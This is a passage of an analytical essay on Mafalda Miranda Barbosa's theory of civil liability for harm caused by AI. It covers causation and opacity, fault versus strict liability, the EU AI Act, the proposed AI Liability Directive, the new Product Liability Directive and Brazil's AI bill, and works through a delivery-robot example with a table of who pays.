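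One of her technical arguments was never sound. She quotes a commentator who claims that a simple neural network cannot learn a text, because probabilities require independent objects and the words in a text depend on one another. But probability theory also covers dependent events, and a language model learns how each word depends on the words before it.

The claim about law does not depend on how well machines perform. Castanheira Neves holds that people in a legal community answer to one another as persons, and for Barbosa the judge's task is to realize this idea in each case. Although she does not put it in quite these words, it follows that a program could write an excellent judgment and still be the wrong author, because it cannot answer to anybody.

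Barbosa admits that a society could choose to see law as a technique for keeping order quickly and efficiently, and that her objections to an algorithmic judge would then lose their force. She argues against that choice from history. Legal positivism, she writes, made lawyers accept any rule whatever its content and so opened the way to despotism, which is why many jurists looked for a moral foundation for law after the Second World War. A positivist could answer that one can call a rule valid law and still refuse to obey it because it is unjust. But this answer relies on a judge who can refuse, and Barbosa worries that an automated court would have no such judge.

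## How does she apply her theory to harm caused by AI?

Barbosa gives her fullest answer in *IA, riscos e responsabilidade*, which grew out of a talk for a University of São Paulo research group in May 2024. She argues that AI makes the traditional causal link unworkable, and that courts should impute the harm to whoever broke a duty or took on a risk. If several companies did so and nobody can tell which of them caused the harm, she would hold them all liable to the victim.

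### Why ordinary proof fails

França (2026), in *Regras para IA*, a Portuguese radio programme on law, asked how an injured person can prove the causal link when even experts cannot explain how an AI system works. Barbosa thinks the law should stop requiring that proof. She starts from the fact that AI systems are connected to networks, act autonomously and depend on data.

She takes two examples of the risks of connected devices from a European Commission report. Iceland warned other countries about a children's smartwatch whose location tracking could have helped strangers reach the child. Germany reported a car radio with security gaps that might have let outsiders into the car's control systems. If such a car crashed, the driver, the carmaker, the radio maker and a hacker would all be possible causes.

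Errors in the data may also come from another AI system, so Barbosa describes an AI system as an ecosystem in which these causes are hard to separate.

She sorts the obstacles to understanding an algorithm into corporate opacity (trade secrecy), cognitive opacity (most people cannot read the code) and technical opacity (with deep learning, even the programmers cannot retrace a decision). A court can order a company to disclose its code, and an expert can explain it to the judge, but neither step overcomes technical opacity.

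### Fault or strict liability?

Barbosa (2020), in *Robots advisors e responsabilidade civil*, had already applied the existing rules to an investor who loses money by following automated advice. The firm that provides the advice may be at fault if it missed an update, failed to fix a programming error or failed to keep hackers out. The Civil Code's presumptions of fault may help the investor, but the firm can rebut them by showing that it took every precaution. A careful firm may well succeed if the loss came from the system's normal autonomous behaviour.

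Product liability has other gaps. Under a Portuguese law of 1989, the producer of a defective product is liable even without being at fault. Barbosa accepts that software is a product, but a system that learns can cause harm without any defect in its design or manufacture, because autonomy is one of its intended features. The producer is also not liable if the defect arose after the product went on the market, or if the science of the time could not have revealed it. The law covers only death, personal injury and damage to property for private use, so it does not cover the investor's purely financial loss.

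She concluded that the legislature had to act. She argued that producers should pay for financial losses too, and should be responsible for necessary updates after the sale. Operators, meaning those who control the risk of a system and benefit from it, should be strictly liable for its special dangers. A business that uses AI to perform a contract should also be liable for it even when the business is not at fault, as it would be for any other tool.

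In 2024 she still preferred fault liability to strict liability in principle. She makes an exception for AI because, as the investor's case shows, fault liability leaves the loss with the victim when everyone has been careful.

### The Parliament's 2020 proposal

In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed a regulation close to what Barbosa wanted. It would have made operators liable, both the person who runs a system and the "backend" operator who continuously defines its features and supplies data and support. The operator of a high-risk system would have been strictly liable and could have escaped liability only by proving *force majeure*, an event beyond anyone's control.

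For other systems, the proposal presumed that the operator was at fault. The operator could rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that it had chosen, monitored and updated the system with care, but not simply by blaming the system's autonomy. It would also have to pay for harm done by an outsider who tampered with the system if the outsider was untraceable or could not pay.

Barbosa welcomed the proposal because Parliament had dropped the idea of making the machine itself liable, combined strict liability with compulsory insurance, and based liability on the risks of each kind of system rather than on causation alone. The operator would also pay less if the victim's own behaviour had contributed to the harm, which fits her comparison of spheres of risk.

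But she found the drafting imprecise. The rules on fault liability did not handle wrongfulness properly, and the text had almost nothing on causation, the hardest problem for victims. She also repeated her general reservation that strict liability usually comes with a cap on compensation.

### From a broken duty to liability

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI, sets duties according to a system's level of risk. It bans some uses and sets the strictest duties for high-risk systems. Providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, must manage its risks, train it on suitable data, protect it against attack and design it so that people can supervise it. Deployers, who use it professionally, must follow the instructions, appoint competent supervisors, monitor the system and check that the input data they control are relevant.

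The Act gives injured people no general right to compensation, so Barbosa connects these duties to Article 483 of the Civil Code. If a duty exists to protect individuals and not only to help the authorities, breaking it may count as the second form of wrongfulness, the breach of a rule that protects others. The court can then presume fault. The breach also creates a sphere of risk that includes every injury compliance could have prevented. The court decides which injuries belong in the sphere by looking at the dangers the duty was meant to avert, not by calculating probabilities.

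Suppose a hospital uses a diagnostic system without appointing anyone competent to supervise it, and the system misses a tumour. Human supervision is meant to catch such errors, so the patient's injury falls within the hospital's sphere. If the hospital's only failing was deleting the system's logs, the injury would probably fall outside that sphere, since keeping logs does not prevent a wrong diagnosis.

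To decide whether supervision could have prevented the injury, the court still has to imagine what a competent supervisor would have done, which brings back part of the but-for test. But Barbosa asks only whether prevention was possible, so the patient has less to prove than under that test. She was unsure how far claimants could rebut the Act's presumption that systems built to certain standards comply with it.

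### The proposed AI Liability Directive

The Commission did not follow Parliament's plan. In September 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It explained that national traditions differed and that the products most suited to strict liability were not yet widely available. It also conceded that existing national rules, particularly on fault, were unsuited to claims over AI.

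Its main remedy was a presumption. Under Article 4(1), a court would presume the causal link between the defendant's fault and the system's output, or its failure to produce one, on three conditions:

- The claimant had proved the defendant's fault, or the court had presumed it. The fault had to consist in breaking a duty of care directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
- It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the output or the failure.
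- The claimant had proved that the output or the failure gave rise to the damage.

Barbosa objected that once the claimant had proved the third condition, nothing seemed left to presume. This is one of her weaker points, because the presumption covered the earlier step, from the defendant's fault to the system's output, where opacity is most likely to defeat a claim.

Her objection to the second condition is stronger. The first condition depends on the purpose of the duty, as her own theory does, but the second depends on probability and so on physical causation. A claimant who could not see inside the system would still have to argue about what had probably happened there. Barbosa thinks it should be enough that the duty was meant to prevent the harm.

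She saw the same confusion in the remaining rules. For high-risk systems, the defendant could block the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise. For other systems, the presumption applied only if the court thought that proof would be excessively difficult. She thought this showed that the Commission had treated causation as a problem of evidence. She also criticized the presumption for being rebuttable. But her own model also lets defendants clear themselves with evidence, so the two approaches differ mainly in what the victim has to show at the start.

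### Program, update or data

In Barbosa's main example, an injury may come from the original program, a later update or the data that the system has collected, and nobody can tell which. Suppose, for instance, that a delivery robot runs into a pedestrian. One company wrote the software, another supplied an update, and a third operates the robot and collects its data. This is uncertain alternative causation, as in the case of the two hunters, but with three companies.

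The pedestrian would get nothing on the traditional view, while Barbosa would make every company with a relevant sphere of risk jointly liable. Which companies those are depends on whether the law requires fault:

| What the court finds | Who pays under fault liability | Who pays if all three are strictly liable |
|---|---|---|
| All three broke a duty meant to prevent such accidents | All three | All three |
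| Only the programmer broke such a duty | The programmer | All three |
| Nobody broke a duty | Nobody | All three |
| All three broke a duty, but the robot had not yet installed the update | The programmer and the operator | The programmer and the operator |

In the last case, the company that supplied the update avoids liability because it can prove that the accident did not come from its risk. Where liability depends on fault, a company can also avoid it by proving that the accident did not result from any breach of duty. Barbosa argues that this places the burden of technical opacity on those who control the system. It should also reduce corporate opacity, since a company that wants to avoid liability has to open its records.

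Under strict liability, the pedestrian must still show that the algorithm was involved in the events that led to her injury. Barbosa regards this as a question of fact, which neither the but-for test nor the NESS test can answer.

She treats hacking separately because two people's contributions may both be necessary. If a hacker could get in only because an operator had been careless, and the operator's duty was meant to keep hackers out, the operator is liable as well.

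Matos (2021), in *Sociedade de informação, responsabilidade civil e seguros*, discussed a similar problem with medical apps. The fault may be in the patient's phone, a device such as a catheter or wristband, or the connection that carries the data. Matos thought joint liability could help. He also supported compulsory insurance and suggested considering a guarantee fund for cases where nobody can identify the faulty part.

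### Companies that did nothing wrong

Joint liability may make two of the three companies pay for an accident they did not cause. Under strict liability, they may have to pay even if they were not careless. Companies that fear such claims might hold back useful products or stop supplying updates that would make older ones safer.

Barbosa does not discuss this danger at length, but her texts offer some answers to it. Under fault liability, a company that fulfilled all its duties pays nothing. In 2020 she also limited strict liability to systems that pose a special danger. She thought strict liability might not suit a tool that everybody relies on, such as an algorithm that maps roads for self-driving cars, or systems that operate in private settings. Insurance would spread the cost. She accepts a compensation fund only as a last resort, because a fund that always paid first would leave nobody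 responsible.

The right to prove innocence is the weakest of her safeguards. If even the programmers cannot retrace a decision, they may be unable to show that their software did not cause the accident. The supplier of the update can produce an installation log, but the maker of the deep learning model may have no comparable evidence and will then stay liable. The victim knows even less, and the company chose the technology. These are convincing reasons to hold a large developer liable, but less convincing for a small firm that supplied one component. Barbosa sets no threshold for minor contributions, though she warns courts to be careful about treating several interdependent companies as sharing one sphere of risk.

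### The European model and Brazil's bill

Barbosa approves of the European decision to base liability on duties, but she thinks too much depends on the Commission, which can change the list of high-risk systems. She also criticizes the lack of strict liability, because if an algorithm corrupts its own data, there may be no breach of duty and so no one who has to pay compensation. She thinks the European rules are based on the assumption that people can control the risks of autonomous systems, when in practice they often cannot.

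She found a better starting point in Brazil's Bill 2338/2023. Article 27 of the version she examined required suppliers and operators to repair the harm in full, however autonomous the system was. They were strictly liable if the system posed a high or excessive risk, and otherwise the bill presumed their fault. They could avoid liability by proving that they had not put the system into circulation, used it or profited from it, or that the harm came solely from the victim, a third party or an external chance event.

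But strict liability applied only "to the extent of their participation" in the damage. Barbosa objected that a company might not have participated in the causal sense at all, and that often nobody could measure each company's contribution. In the robot case, the pedestrian would again have to show how much of the accident came from the program, the update and the data.

### What has changed since 2024

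The journal accepted Barbosa's article on 20 October 2024, before most of these plans changed, so the effect of the changes on her argument has to be inferred from what she had already written.

In February 2025 the Commission said it foresaw no agreement on the AI Liability Directive, and it withdrew the proposal later that year. The withdrawal removed the presumption Barbosa disliked, but also the help the directive would have given claimants under national fault rules. Portuguese courts can still adopt her reading of Article 483. Strict liability would require a statute, which Portugal could have passed even under the proposed directive.

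Brazil's Senate approved a rewritten bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The new text left liability to the Civil Code, the consumer code and other existing laws, and required judges to reverse the burden of proof where the workings of an AI system made proof too onerous for the victim. It removed both the limit that Barbosa had criticized and the express rule of strict liability that she had praised. Brazilian courts may still impose strict liability under the Civil Code's general clause on risky activities.

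The European Union reformed product liability, a subject that Barbosa's 2024 article mentions only in passing. The European Parliament and the Council signed the new Product Liability Directive, *Diretiva (UE) 2024/2853 do Parlamento Europeu e do Conselho* (2024), three days after the journal accepted her article. The law firm Morais Leitão explained in *New rules on product liability* (2024) that the directive extends the rules to digital goods and adds compensation for psychological harm and corrupted data. Pérez García (2025), in *La responsabilidad por los daños causados por productos defectuosos*, noted that it also covers digital services and new defendants such as platforms. Covering digital services eases a difficulty Barbosa raised in 2020, when she wrote that products and services were hard to tell apart online.

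The directive adopts part of her 2020 programme. Manufacturers stay liable for defects that come from updates under their control, or from a failure to supply updates needed for safety. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective, so a manufacturer can no longer treat a product's autonomy as something that arose after the sale. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly liable. But the directive does not cover purely financial loss, so the investor who followed bad automated advice would still need another basis for a claim.

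The Product Liability Directive departs further from Barbosa's theory in its treatment of causation. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, that the defect caused the harm, or both, but the claimant must first show that whatever the court presumes is likely. Barbosa had criticized the AI Liability Directive for relying on probability in the same way.

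Portugal has until 9 December 2026 to transpose the new rules, and it had not done so when Gonçalves (2026) wrote about them in *A responsabilidade objetiva da IA* at the end of August. The rules apply only to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, so the 1989 law, with the gaps Barbosa described, will govern claims over older systems for years.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will also come later than she expected. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Branco (2026) noted in *Bruxelas dá tempo. Os tribunais não têm* that the courts have no time to spare, despite the extra time from Brussels. Until the duties apply, a claimant cannot rely on a breach of them to establish a sphere of risk. Barbosa's theory still allows a claim, because she holds that a duty of care can exist without a statute. But the claimant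 must persuade the court that the company owed such a duty, which the man with legionnaires' disease failed to do in Lisbon.
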